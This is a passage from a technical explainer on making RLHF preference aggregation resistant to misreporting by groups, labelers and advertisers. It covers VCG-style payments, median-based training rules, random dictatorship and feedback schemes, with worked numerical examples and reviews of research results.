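where wᵢ and rᵢ are the group's true size and true rewards. The last term depends only on what the others report, so group i cannot change it. The first two terms add up to the provider's own objective, calculated with group i's true size and preferences. If group i reports honestly, training picks the model that makes this sum as large as possible. If it lies, training maximises something else, and the sum can only fall or stay the same. This works for lies about size as well as preferences, and it works even if the other groups are lying.

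The same reasoning shows that an honest group does at least as well by joining as it would by staying out and using the others' model, π₋ᵢ, for free, because training could have picked π₋ᵢ.

With a KL penalty, the payment has a simpler form. The model trained without group i satisfies

λ · log π₋ᵢ(x) = λ · log π₀(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼrⱼ(x) − constant

Using this to replace the other groups' rewards in W₋ᵢ(π) gives a constant minus λ · KL(π, π₋ᵢ). The payment is therefore

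λ · KL(π, π₋ᵢ)

So a group pays in proportion to how far it moves the model from where the others would have put it.

### The three-response example with payments

Without group 1, the model would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.27 and 0.67, and group 2's total benefit would be 2.610. When group 1 takes part and reports honestly, group 2's benefit falls to 1.943, a loss of 0.667. But group 1 also keeps the model closer to the starting model, which lowers the KL divergence from 0.305 to 0.044. Subtracting this reduction of 0.261 from group 2's loss gives group 1's payment, 0.406.

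The table gives totals for all three members of group 1 when group 2 is honest. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Group 1's report | Benefit | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.943 | 0.406 | 1.537 |
| Lowers only C, to zero | 2.123 | 0.614 | 1.509 |
| Backs only A | 2.143 | 0.925 | 1.219 |
| Claims six members | 2.517 | 1.233 | 1.284 |
| Claims six members and backs only A | 2.927 | 2.544 | 0.383 |

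Every lie raises group 1's benefit but raises its payment by more. The difference varies a lot. Lowering only C reduces group 1's net gain by just 0.028, although it reduces group 2's benefit by 0.141.

Payments generally do little to deter small lies, because a group that exaggerates slightly loses very little. Its net gain is highest when it is honest and almost flat near that peak. Sun and colleagues simulated 100,000 random games with five groups and ten responses, in which one group moved some of its score from its worst response to its best. Making the lie ten times as large made the extra benefit about eight times as large and the loss in net gain about 77 times as large.

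### How much freedom the provider has

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider has few options if it wants a simpler or cheaper payment rule that still makes honesty optimal. With a KL penalty, any two strategyproof payment rules for the same training rule differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. The provider can add a fee or discount based on the other groups' reports, but it can't change how much more a group pays for one report than for another.

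The reason is that strategyproofness nearly fixes the difference in price between two nearly identical reports. If one cost noticeably more than the other, some group would lie to get the cheaper one. A group's preferences can be changed into any others through a path of tiny steps, so fixing the price difference at each step also fixes the difference between the first and last reports. Group sizes are whole numbers, so they can't change in tiny steps. But a group that reports liking all responses equally gets the same model whatever size it claims, so the path can change size at that point.

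Two further requirements narrow the choice of payments even more. If the provider must never pay a group, every strategyproof rule charges at least the affine maximizer payment. If no honest group may end up with a net loss, the provider can in some cases add almost nothing to that payment. This happens, for example, when the starting model almost never gives a group's favourite response and all the other groups oppose that response. The group gets hardly any benefit, so even a small extra fee would leave it with a net loss.

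If the measured rewards are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens to the earlier limit of 2wᵢε on what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. The factor of two arises because the proof switches from true rewards to measured ones and back, losing up to wᵢε each time. For group 1 and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.06, which is more than the 0.028 the group loses by lowering C, so such an error could make that lie worth telling. The bound does not cover lies about size, and it still assumes that training finds the best model for the measured rewards.

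To work out the bills, the provider also needs to know which model it would have trained without each group. That takes one extra training run per group, so a company with ten departments would need eleven runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can look for the best substitute among the intermediate models it saved during the main run. This needs no extra training, and payments stay non-negative. But a group's report affects which models the provider saves, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, although a group would struggle to exploit this in practice.
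- The provider can train without each group but stop early. The comparison then depends only on the other groups' reports, which keeps the rule strategyproof. However, the half-trained model may serve the others worse than the final one does, in which case the provider has to pay the group.

In theory, the provider could also use the KL formula to avoid the extra runs. The model without group i is proportional to π(x) · exp(−wᵢrᵢ(x)/λ), so the provider could estimate the bill by reweighting responses from the final model. This works only if training reached the exact optimum. It also becomes unreliable for large groups, because the estimate depends heavily on responses the final model almost never gives.

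### Tests on a language model

Sun and colleagues also tested the payments in their two-group experiments with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model far behind current ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by pretending to dislike what the other group liked. With payments, honest reporting gave the group its highest net gain in every case.

Additional tests with three groups show how large the charges can get. In one test, a group of four valued helpfulness, a group of five valued harmlessness and a group of three valued humour. When the group of four claimed six members, its benefit stayed at 1.05 and its net gain at 0.43. When it claimed eight, its benefit rose to 3.54 but it owed 5.37, a net loss of 1.83. The smaller lie had no effect because the provider chose from a finite set of blended models, and the same one still came out best.

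This finite set also makes the results less surprising, because the proof that honesty is optimal works for any fixed list of models, provided that the provider picks the best one on the list. The tests show how much groups gain and lose by lying with a real language model, but they do not show what happens when ordinary training stops short of the best model. The groups were also simulated, so no real people decided whether to lie or paid real money.

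### Charging individual labelers

A developer could also charge the people who supply the feedback. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider labelers who show how strongly they favour each answer by assigning it a probability, instead of just picking one. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers 60%, and all the others give it 20%. One way to combine these opinions is to take the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The first answer then gets 33%. If the first labeler claims 87% instead of 60%, that answer gets about the 60% she wanted.

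To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the combined opinion that minimises the total distance to all the labelers' opinions, and charge each labeler for the extra distance that her report imposes on the others. These payments are easier to compute than VCG payments usually are, and they prove that the mechanism is strategyproof. They suggest that a government could collect the payments as taxes, or that an AI company could deduct them from labelers' pay. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, did not test the payments.

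The proof assumes that a labeler's dissatisfaction equals the distance between her opinion and the combined one, in the same units as money. Many hired labelers probably don't care where the combined opinion ends up and only want to keep their charges low. Their best strategy is to report what they expect the others to report, so the charge rewards conformity instead of honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses VCG-style charges alongside older schemes that pay people for truthful answers nobody can check directly. The older schemes may suit hired labelers better.

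Another difficulty is that most labelers compare responses and never report a reward or a probability. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines VCG payments with comparisons. A planner asks each participant to choose between pairs of options, uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate what each option costs that participant, and bases the payments on the estimates. With high probability, any gain from lying stays below a limit proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per participant, so quadrupling K halves the limit.

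They tested this on a simulated electricity market in which households agreed to adjust their heating or cooling. After 1,000 comparisons per household, the most profitable of four lies gained 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid households whatever their answers implied the adjustment cost them. But 1,000 comparisons is a lot to ask, given that nobody in OpenAI's public-input exercise reviewed more than twenty prompts. The proof also requires preferences that depend linearly on known features and a planner who can find the best option exactly. Neither assumption is safe when the options are all the models that training could produce.

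### Advertisers and chatbot replies

Advertisers already pay for influence. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction for companies that want a chatbot's replies to mention them. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a seller of music lessons and a seller of instruments might both pay to influence the reply. The objective has the same form as Sun and colleagues', with advertisers in place of groups. The KL penalty protects the user by keeping the reply close to what the chatbot would have said without the advertisers.

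Soumalias and colleagues argue that ordinary VCG payments would fail here. The payments make honesty optimal only if the provider finds the exact best model, which is not feasible for every question a user asks. If the provider settles for a merely good model, an advertiser may be able to steer it to a better one by lying.

MOSAIC avoids this by not training a model at all. It generates a list of candidate replies, gives each a probability based on the advertisers' reported rewards, and draws one at random. The payments come from a method that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, and they make honesty optimal for any list of candidates, however short. An honest advertiser's expected net gain is

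λ · log( average of exp(rᵢ/λ) over the replies the chatbot would have given without it )

In the three-response example, replacing rᵢ with group 1's total reward, 3r₁, gives a net gain of 1.537, the same as before. So on a fixed list of candidates, MOSAIC is a VCG-style payment for a problem small enough to solve exactly.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with a chat version of Llama 2 7B, on 50 questions with two invented advertisers each. Twenty candidate replies were enough to come close to the best possible result if the model writing them knew who the advertisers were. The platform keeps the revenue. Advertisers that contributed more to the total value of the reply usually had larger net gains (correlation 0.8).

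Honesty is optimal once the list of candidate replies exists, but the advertisers' descriptions of themselves shape that list. Soumalias and colleagues assume these descriptions are accurate and easy to verify. An honest advertiser can also end up with a net loss if it dislikes some of the likely replies. Staying out does not solve this, because the chatbot may still give a reply that hurts the advertiser.

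### Rich groups and poor groups

All these proofs assume that a unit of benefit is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Suppose instead that group 1 is rich and values each unit of benefit at two units of money. If it reports honestly, its net gain in money is 2 × 1.943 − 0.406 = 3.480. If it claims six members, its net gain is 2 × 2.517 − 1.233 = 3.801. No other report would do better, because three people who would pay twice as much have the same incentives under the payment rule as six people. A poor group has the opposite incentive and may understate its size to save money.

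Checking group sizes helps only partly, because group 1 can still lower the score it reports for C, for a net gain of 3.632.

How serious this is depends on who is paying. Advertisers expect to pay for influence, and in a company, head office can adjust departments' budgets. For a chatbot that serves the public, charging for influence would mean selling political influence to the highest bidder. Giving each group the same number of tokens would treat them equally, but if the tokens had no other use, a group would lose nothing by spending them all to misreport its preferences.

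A platform could instead reward honesty with future influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform updates each worker's weight after every round of feedback, aiming to give honest workers more influence or payment in the long run. This can only motivate people who expect to take part again.

### Groups that collude

Strategyproofness doesn't stop several groups from gaining by lying together. If both groups in the example report that they like all three responses equally, neither changes the starting model, so neither pays anything. Each then has a net gain of 1.900 instead of 1.537.

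They can do even better by pretending to agree. If both claim to care only about B, the model gives B 99.5% of the time. Because the groups appear to want the same thing, each pays only 0.075 and has a net gain of 2.023. The provider collects 0.150 instead of 0.812, and its model ends up much further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 1.064 instead of 0.044.

Each group would do better by secretly breaking such a deal and reporting honestly. If group 1 breaks the second deal, its net gain rises from 2.023 to 2.130, while group 2's falls to 1.122. But the extra gain is small, and groups that train a model together every year could punish cheating the following year. The provider could keep reports secret so that groups can't check whether the others kept their word, though the finished model would give them a good clue.

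A group can also collude with itself by splitting up. If group 1 registers as three groups of one, it has told no lie about its preferences or its total size, and the trained model is the same. But its total bill falls from 0.406 to 0.134. For small groups, the payment is roughly

(wᵢ² / 2λ) · (variance of rᵢ under π)

so a group half the size pays about a quarter as much, and splitting into three cuts the total to about a third. The provider can prevent this by deciding in advance what counts as a group. Without such a rule, a faction of a thousand people who register separately would pay almost nothing for their combined influence.

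### What happens to the money

The bills depend mainly on how much the groups disagree and not at all on what the training costs. If both groups in the example had group 1's preferences, each would pay only 0.100, for jointly pushing the model further from its starting point than either would alone.

Returning the money to the groups can make lying profitable again. Suppose the provider splits the money it collects equally between the two groups. If both are honest, each gets back what it paid and has a net gain of 1.943. If group 1 lowers its score for C, the total collected rises, and its larger refund brings its net gain to 1.997. A refund avoids this problem only if it does not depend on the group's own report. Such refunds usually do not add up to the amount collected, and Landolt and colleagues list this failure to balance the budget among the known weaknesses of VCG.

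If the provider keeps the payments, it profits from disagreement and has a reason to invite groups that will clash. This matters less within a company, where the money only moves from one department's budget to another's. A public body could give the payments to a cause that none of the groups has a stake in. If the payments don't cover the cost of training, the provider can add a fixed entry fee without changing the incentive to report honestly, but groups that expect to gain less than the fee will stay out.

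### Objectives that do not fit

The payments work because the objective adds up the groups' benefits, so the provider can separate one group's benefit from the total and charge that group for its effect on the others. Sun and colleagues note that this fails for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the benefit of the worst-off group, and for Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' benefits together.

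Under MaxMin, sometimes no payment rule can make a group honest whether it is keen or lukewarm. Suppose there are two responses, A and C, with no KL penalty and no requirement that each group's highest reward be 1. Group 2 gets 1 from C and nothing from A, while Group 1 likes only A. If Group 1 is keen, with a reward of 1 for A, the fairest model gives A half the time. If it is lukewarm, with a reward of 0.5, the model has to give A two-thirds of the time to make the groups equally well off. A keen group would therefore gain 1/6 by pretending to be lukewarm, so the charge for a lukewarm report must be at least 1/6 higher to deter it. But the extra share of A is worth only 1/12 to a group that really is lukewarm, so that group would pretend to be keen to avoid the higher charge.

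In general, a training rule has a payment rule that makes honesty optimal only if it passes a test called cycle monotonicity. The test applies to every chain of possible preferences and sizes that ends where it started. The gain at each step is how much better off a group with the new preferences and size is if it reports honestly than if it repeats the previous report. The gains along each chain must add up to at least zero. The MaxMin example fails with a chain of two steps, since the keen group's gain is −1/6 and the lukewarm group's is 1/12, which add up to −1/12. Sun and colleagues leave open whether there is a simpler test.

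A provider that maximizes the sum of the groups' benefits can still protect a disadvantaged group by counting that group's benefit two or three times. The payments then need only a small adjustment, as long as the provider chooses these multipliers before seeing any reports. But the provider has to decide in advance who is disadvantaged, whereas under MaxMin the reports determine this.

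## Which training rules resist misreporting without payments?

A developer who can't charge for influence can choose a training rule under which exaggerating has no effect. The oldest such rule is to use the median. Suppose three parties want a model at positions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on some scale, such as how cautious it should be. If training puts the model at the mean of their reports, honest reports put it at 0.53, but the third party can move it to 0.9 by reporting 2.0. If training uses the median, the model stays at 0.5 however much the third party exaggerates. That party can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which takes the model further from where it wants it. Similarly, the first party can move the median only by reporting more than 0.5, and the second already has the model where it wants it.

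The median depends on how many reports lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so it doesn't protect against extra accounts. If the third party registers two more accounts and reports 0.9 from each, the median of the five reports is 0.9.

### One scale and several

The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal position and likes the model less the further it moves from there in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules for such preferences that ask only for ideal positions, treat everyone alike, and never choose an outcome when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. He showed that the strategyproof ones all add a fixed set of imaginary "phantom" reports to the real ones and take the median of them all, as Jia (2026) recounts in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*.

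With three real reports, there are two phantoms. Putting one at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Putting both at 0.6 keeps the model at 0.6 unless all three reports fall on the same side of 0.6. A developer could use phantoms to hold a model near a default, much as a KL penalty does, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

On a single scale, the median also minimises the total distance from people's ideals. In the example, the total is 0.7 at the median and 0.73 at the mean. If people's dissatisfaction equals the distance between their ideal and the outcome, the median resists misreporting without adding to total dissatisfaction.

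With several scales, the developer can take the median on each one separately (the coordinate-wise median). This remains strategyproof if people care only about the straight-line distance between the outcome and their ideal. The total distance can now exceed the minimum, but never by more than about 55%, however many people and scales there are. Jia proves that with three or more people, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and doesn't use chance has a better worst case. Treating people unequally can help a little in small groups. With four people and at least three scales, counting one person's report twice lowers the worst case from at least 49% above the minimum to 41%. This advantage disappears as the population grows.

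Medians also limit how far a saboteur can move the model. Strategyproofness alone doesn't guarantee this, because always choosing the lowest report is strategyproof but lets one person lower the result as far as he likes. With three or more people, a single extreme report can't move the median outside the range of the other reports.

When a rule takes the median on each of several scales, someone has to choose the scales, and that choice can change the outcome. Suppose three people's ideals for length and warmth are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median length and median warmth are both 0, so the first person gets exactly what she wants. If the developer instead measures the same ideals by length plus warmth and length minus warmth, the medians are 1 and 0. That corresponds to length 0.5 and warmth 0.5, halfway between the other two people's ideals.

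The other difficulty is that a labeler's preferences on one scale may depend on the outcome on another, which can give her a reason to lie again. Suppose her ideal is a long, warm answer, but she wants short answers to be brisk. The other two labelers both want short answers but disagree about warmth, so her report decides it. If she honestly asks for a long, warm answer, she gets a short, warm one. If she asks for a long, brisk answer instead, she gets a short, brisk one, which she prefers.

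### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Labelers in RLHF don't report ideal positions. They compare responses, and their choices reveal, with some noise, how much they care about each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a training rule that applies the median to these estimated preferences. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

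1. For each labeler separately, the developer finds the preference parameters that make her actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Around each estimate, the developer draws a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the labeler's true parameters. The region is narrow for features that her comparisons tested well and wide for the others.
3. The developer takes the coordinate-wise median of one set of parameters from each labeler's region, and does this for every possible combination. The result is a set of plausible medians.
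4. The developer scores each candidate model by the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians, and picks the model with the highest score.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It steers training away from models that look good only because the data about them are thin.

Suppose three labelers value humour at −1, 3 and 1. A rule that adds these values gets 3 and makes the model funny. If the first labeler reports −5 instead, the total falls to −1 and the model becomes humourless. The median is 1 in both cases, so this exaggeration doesn't change the result of a rule that uses the median.

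Labelers care about the finished model, though, so it is not enough that nobody can profitably shift the median. To connect the median to the model, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable outcomes fill a box, meaning that the model can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest value, whatever it does with the others. The best model for the median labeler then maximizes every feature whose median value is positive and minimizes every feature whose median value is negative. Because only the signs matter, the procedure amounts to a majority vote on each feature when the number of labelers is odd and the estimates are perfect, and nobody gains by voting against her own preference or by overstating it.

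Without the box assumption, a labeler can benefit from lying. Suppose the model can offer either detail or humour, but not both, and offers whichever has the higher median reported value. One of three labelers values detail at 2 and humour at 1. The other two value detail at 0 and 3, and both value humour at 2.5. If she is honest, the medians are 2 for detail and 2.5 for humour, so the model offers humour. If she claims to value detail at 3, its median rises to 3 and the model offers detail, which she prefers. The box assumption is hard to satisfy because trade-offs like this are common in writing. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

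### How much lying can gain and how much welfare is lost

Because the developer only has estimates, the rule is approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains from misreporting at most

C · κᵢ · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

where d is the number of features, k the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons each one makes, and C a constant. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the limit. The factor κᵢ is larger when the pairs shown to the labeler leave some features poorly tested. It has to account for every model that training might produce, because a lie could lead to any of them. The labeler can't change κᵢ by lying, since it depends on the pairs she sees and not on her answers.

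The remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation errors. Suppose a labeler values humour at 0.1, and in each of 100 comparisons one response has one unit more humour than the other. She picks the funnier response 52.5% of the time on average, but there is about a 27% chance that she picks it in fewer than half the comparisons and so appears to dislike humour. Exaggerating her preference makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration does no harm, because it only makes her vote more likely to count on the side she really favours. The limit on lost welfare is the same whether labelers are honest or use this kind of strategy.

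That limit, as an average per labeler, has two parts:

C · √( d · log(k/δ) / k ) + C · k · κ* · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first part is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second part is the loss from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labelers unless each of them also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of labelers requires about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. With 100 labelers, 15 features, δ at 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons each, the second part is still nearly 5 times C · κ*. The true loss may be much smaller than this, but the guarantee says little at the scale of existing datasets, in which a typical labeler makes dozens of comparisons.

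The first part also depends on how preferences are distributed. The proof assumes that the median labeler's preferences get close to the average as more labelers join, which happens if preferences are spread evenly around the average but not if they are lopsided. For example, if nine in ten people value a feature at −0.1 and the rest value it at 5, the average is 0.41 but the median is −0.1. Adding more labelers from the same population won't close that gap.

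In lopsided cases, the median can produce a response that everyone dislikes, even when the box assumption holds and everyone reports truthfully. Suppose each of three labelers mildly likes two features of a response, valuing them at 1 each, and strongly dislikes a third, valuing it at −3. The disliked feature is humour for one, formality for another and detail for the last. Each feature then has a median value of 1, so the model provides all three. Every labeler gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, whereas a response with none of these features would have given each of them 0.

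### Summarising a model by one vector

In that example, a direct vote between the two answers would have been unanimous. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that take such votes, using a simplified description of a trained model. They assume that the model always chooses between two answers, that the developer knows which choices it will face, and that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the answers' features.

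For each question, let α be the list of differences between the first answer's features and the second's, and let p be the probability that the model gives the first answer. The model's impact is

ψ = average over questions of α · (p − ½)

The impact is how much the model changes the average value of each feature of its answers, compared with choosing each answer by coin flip. A person's welfare, relative to the same coin flip, is the sum over all features of her preference parameter for the feature times the impact on it.

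Suppose two questions are equally common. In the first, one answer is more detailed by 1 and otherwise the same. In the second, one answer is more detailed by 1 but less funny by 1. If a model gives the more detailed answer 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its impact is 0.3 on detail and −0.1 on humour. Someone who values detail at 2 and humour at 1 gets welfare of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Each person's welfare would be the same under any other model with the same impact.

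This makes training rules much easier to compare. A model's probabilities depend on its parameters in a complicated way, but everyone's welfare is a simple sum once the impact is known. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning any weighted average of two achievable impacts is also achievable.

### Voting on each question

Under the first type of rule, each person's reported preferences count as a vote for one answer to each question, and the developer combines the votes on each question separately. The model might always give the majority's answer, or give each answer in proportion to its votes. Any method of combining votes works if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and the model always gives an answer that everyone votes for.

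Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such rules are strategyproof. A person's report affects each question only through her vote on it, and voting for the answer she prefers can only push the model towards that answer. Her welfare is an average over the questions, so what happens on one question never changes what she wants on another. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each vote has only two options and the assumption about preferences rules out interactions between votes.

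The guarantee doesn't cover deals between voters. Suppose three people decide two questions by majority. On the first, one person would gain 5 from a yes and the other two would each lose 1. On the second, a different person would gain 5 and the others would each lose 1. If everyone votes honestly, both answers are no. If the two people with strong preferences agree to vote yes on both questions, each of them gains 4 and the third loses 2. This deal raises the total because trading votes lets people express how strongly they feel. A deal between people with weak preferences could instead lower it.

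Random dictatorship belongs to the same family if the developer fixes each person's odds of being drawn in advance. Each person's expected welfare is the same whether the developer draws one person for all questions, draws a new person for each question, or has the model give each answer with a probability equal to the combined odds of the people who voted for it.

Implemented literally, a lottery over people would require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer can replace these with a single model. The average of everyone's ideal impacts is also achievable, and each impact in the interior of the achievable set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters. The developer therefore computes the average and finds the model that produces it. If there is only one question and seven of ten people prefer the first answer, that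 model gives the first answer 70% of the time. With many questions, the model matches the average shift in every feature but may not match the vote share on each question. If the assumptions hold, only the shifts in features affect welfare.

If everyone has the same ideal model, no single model can reach the target exactly, because answering with complete certainty would take infinitely large parameters, but a model can come as close as the developer wants. A more serious limitation is that the results apply exactly only if the features stay fixed and training adjusts a final layer that weighs them. Ordinary training also changes how a language model represents text, so the guarantee is then only as good as the approximation that the features are fixed.

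### Can labelers manipulate pooled RLHF?

Two results about RLHF seem to contradict each other because a labeler can misstate how strongly she feels in only one of the settings studied. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler can manipulate RLHF, while Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as labelers' choices become more consistent.

In the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, labeler 1 values response b more than response a by 1/4, but reports a difference of 3/4. The lie works because the training rule adds up the strengths of people's preferences. If the rule counted only which response she prefers, the lie would change nothing, since she prefers b either way.

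Pooled RLHF lies between these two cases. Suppose ten labelers contribute equally, and the trained model faces the same pairs that they judged. If there is only one pair, the model gives each response as often as the labelers chose it. A labeler whose true gap is 1/4 picks b 56% of the time if she answers as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If she answers as though her gap were ten times as large, she picks b 92% of the time, and the model gives b 3.6 percentage points more often. If she always picks b, the increase is 4.4 points. A labeler with a gap of 5 already picks her favourite 99.3% of the time, so she can add less than a tenth of a point by exaggerating.

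Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that, as long as labelers' choices contain some randomness, any labeler gains by answering as if all her preferences were stronger than they are, and that claiming still stronger ones is always better. The gain is small if every labeler is decisive about every pair. Their bound on the difference from random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as the smallest gap any labeler sees between two responses grows, so a single near-tie makes the bound weak.

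A labeler's best strategy is to pick the response she prefers every time, whatever the other labelers do. This is an odd kind of misreport, because each individual answer is true. A developer who asks "Which response is better?" would consider her careful, not dishonest. Exaggeration also has a limit. If all ten labelers follow this strategy, pooled RLHF becomes random dictatorship, and none of them can gain anything more.

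But this removes the information about intensity that the noise in honest answers carried. Suppose nine of the ten slightly prefer a chatbot that doesn't mention financial aid, by 0.2 each, and the tenth needs the information and prefers a chatbot that mentions it, by 5. Mentioning aid is better in total, by 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. With noisy answers, the nine choose the response that mentions aid 45% of the time and the tenth almost always chooses it, so the trained model mentions aid 50% of the time. Once everyone answers decisively, the model mentions it 10% of the time.

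### What ignoring intensity costs

Compared with a coin flip, always mentioning financial aid would give these ten people a total benefit of 1.6. Random dictatorship gives them −1.28, which is worse than the coin flip, because nine people gain 0.08 each and the tenth loses 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever odds the developer fixes. With at least two features, there is always some combination of preferences that leaves random dictatorship with an arbitrarily small share of the best total. In their worst case, the people who lose are a person or small group with a very strong preference that most others weakly oppose.

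Random dictatorship's unlimited loss is worse than the 1/k bound on strategyproof rules because the two results measure benefit differently. The proof of the 1/k bound assumes that each of the k labelers values her favourite response at 1 and every other response at 0 or more. If each labeler is equally likely to be drawn, each gets her favourite at least 1/k of the time. The expected total is then at least 1, and the highest possible total is k, so random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the highest possible total. Wojtowicz and colleagues put no limit on how strongly a person can feel, and they count an answer she dislikes as a loss, so one person's large loss can cancel everyone else's gains. The results also differ in scope, since the 1/k bound applies to all strategyproof rules when people may have any preferences, whereas the unlimited loss is specific to random dictatorship.

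To test whether real preferences resemble the worst case, the team estimated preferences from four sets of pairwise choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food-rescue programme chose which organisation should receive a donation. The third came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups. The fourth was Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which 2,387 people compared chatbot responses. The table shows the share of the best total that the group loses under random dictatorship with equal odds. It also shows the majority's average lead over the minority on a question, and how often the estimated preferences correctly predicted choices the team had held back.

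| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority's average lead | Held-back choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are substantial but far below the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed about how much each mattered, while on trolley problems and chatbot responses they often disagreed about which features were good as well. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than either pooled RLHF or the model with the highest total welfare.

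The figures for trolley problems are the least reliable. The estimates predicted only 60% of the held-back choices, and guessing would get about half right, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise. All four figures also depend on inferring how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a labeler who cares a great deal but answers carelessly looks almost indifferent. If a minority has strong preferences that its answers don't reveal, the calculation will understate the minority's loss.

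Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare each left some of the people who compared chatbot responses worse off than a coin flip would have. The team therefore also tried guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. The developer maximises total welfare subject to these minimums, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below theirs. No one in the data fell below their minimum, but average welfare declined as the team raised the minimums, and a few people whose minimums were hard to meet accounted for most of the decline.

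Such floors depend on reported intensity, so people can gain by seeming badly treated. The strictest version maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do. Labeler 1 defeated that method by pretending to get nothing from response a. In the data, a few people had floors that were hard to meet, and meeting them made everyone else much worse off. Someone who faked an extreme preference under a welfare floor could have the same effect.

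A developer can protect a minority without creating this incentive if it decides what to protect before anyone reports. Voting by question allows a different threshold for each question, so the developer could have the chatbot mention financial aid unless more than 95% of people vote against it. In the example with ten people, one vote would be enough to keep the information in, and honesty would still be everyone's best strategy. But the developer has to know in advance which questions matter intensely to a few people, and those people can't convey this through their votes under a strategyproof rule.

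## Can the way feedback is gathered make lying costly or detectable?

A developer can also keep the same training rule but change how it collects feedback, so that lying makes a person worse off or can be detected.

### Work that people have to live with

Most feedback has no consequences for the person who gives it. A labeler who picks the response she likes less never has to use it. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from people's own work instead, because people have to live with the results of that work. A cook who wants a kitchen robot to use more chilli than her housemates like could over-season her own dinner while the robot watches, but she would then have to eat it. The researchers call an arrangement "collegial" if people get a large enough part of their reward through their own actions.

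In their model, a person chooses what to do so as to maximise

β × (her reward from her own work) + (her average reward from what the machine then does)

where β measures how much her own work matters to her compared with the machine's behaviour. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Doing anything other than her best work costs her at least 1, which counts as β, and the machine can give her at most M in return. So if β is greater than M, no lie pays, whatever rule the machine uses to combine what it learns from different people. If rewards need not be whole numbers, a lie may cost less than 1, and the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. With M at 10 and γ at 0.5, β would have to exceed 20. In a task with many steps, M and γ should refer to totals for the whole task, since a small sacrifice in one step might change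 everything the machine does later.

A smaller stake still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose the other two voters split between one voter's second and third choices. Voting for her favourite then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice elects it, so she gains by lying if she values that option at more than 1/3. This holds for one third of all possible sets of values.

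Now suppose she also has to live with whatever she votes for, with β = 1. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 if she is honest and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 if she lies, so she has no reason to lie. The share of values that make lying worthwhile falls from 1/3 to 1/9. For any β, this share is 1/(3 + 6β), so β = 10 would leave less than 2%. Some voters would still gain by lying, because a person who likes two options almost equally loses almost nothing by voting for the one she likes slightly less.

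The stake may have to be very large in practice. In a simulation on a small grid, a strategic participant became honest only when β was above 100, meaning she cared more than a hundred times as much about her own work as about the machine's behaviour.

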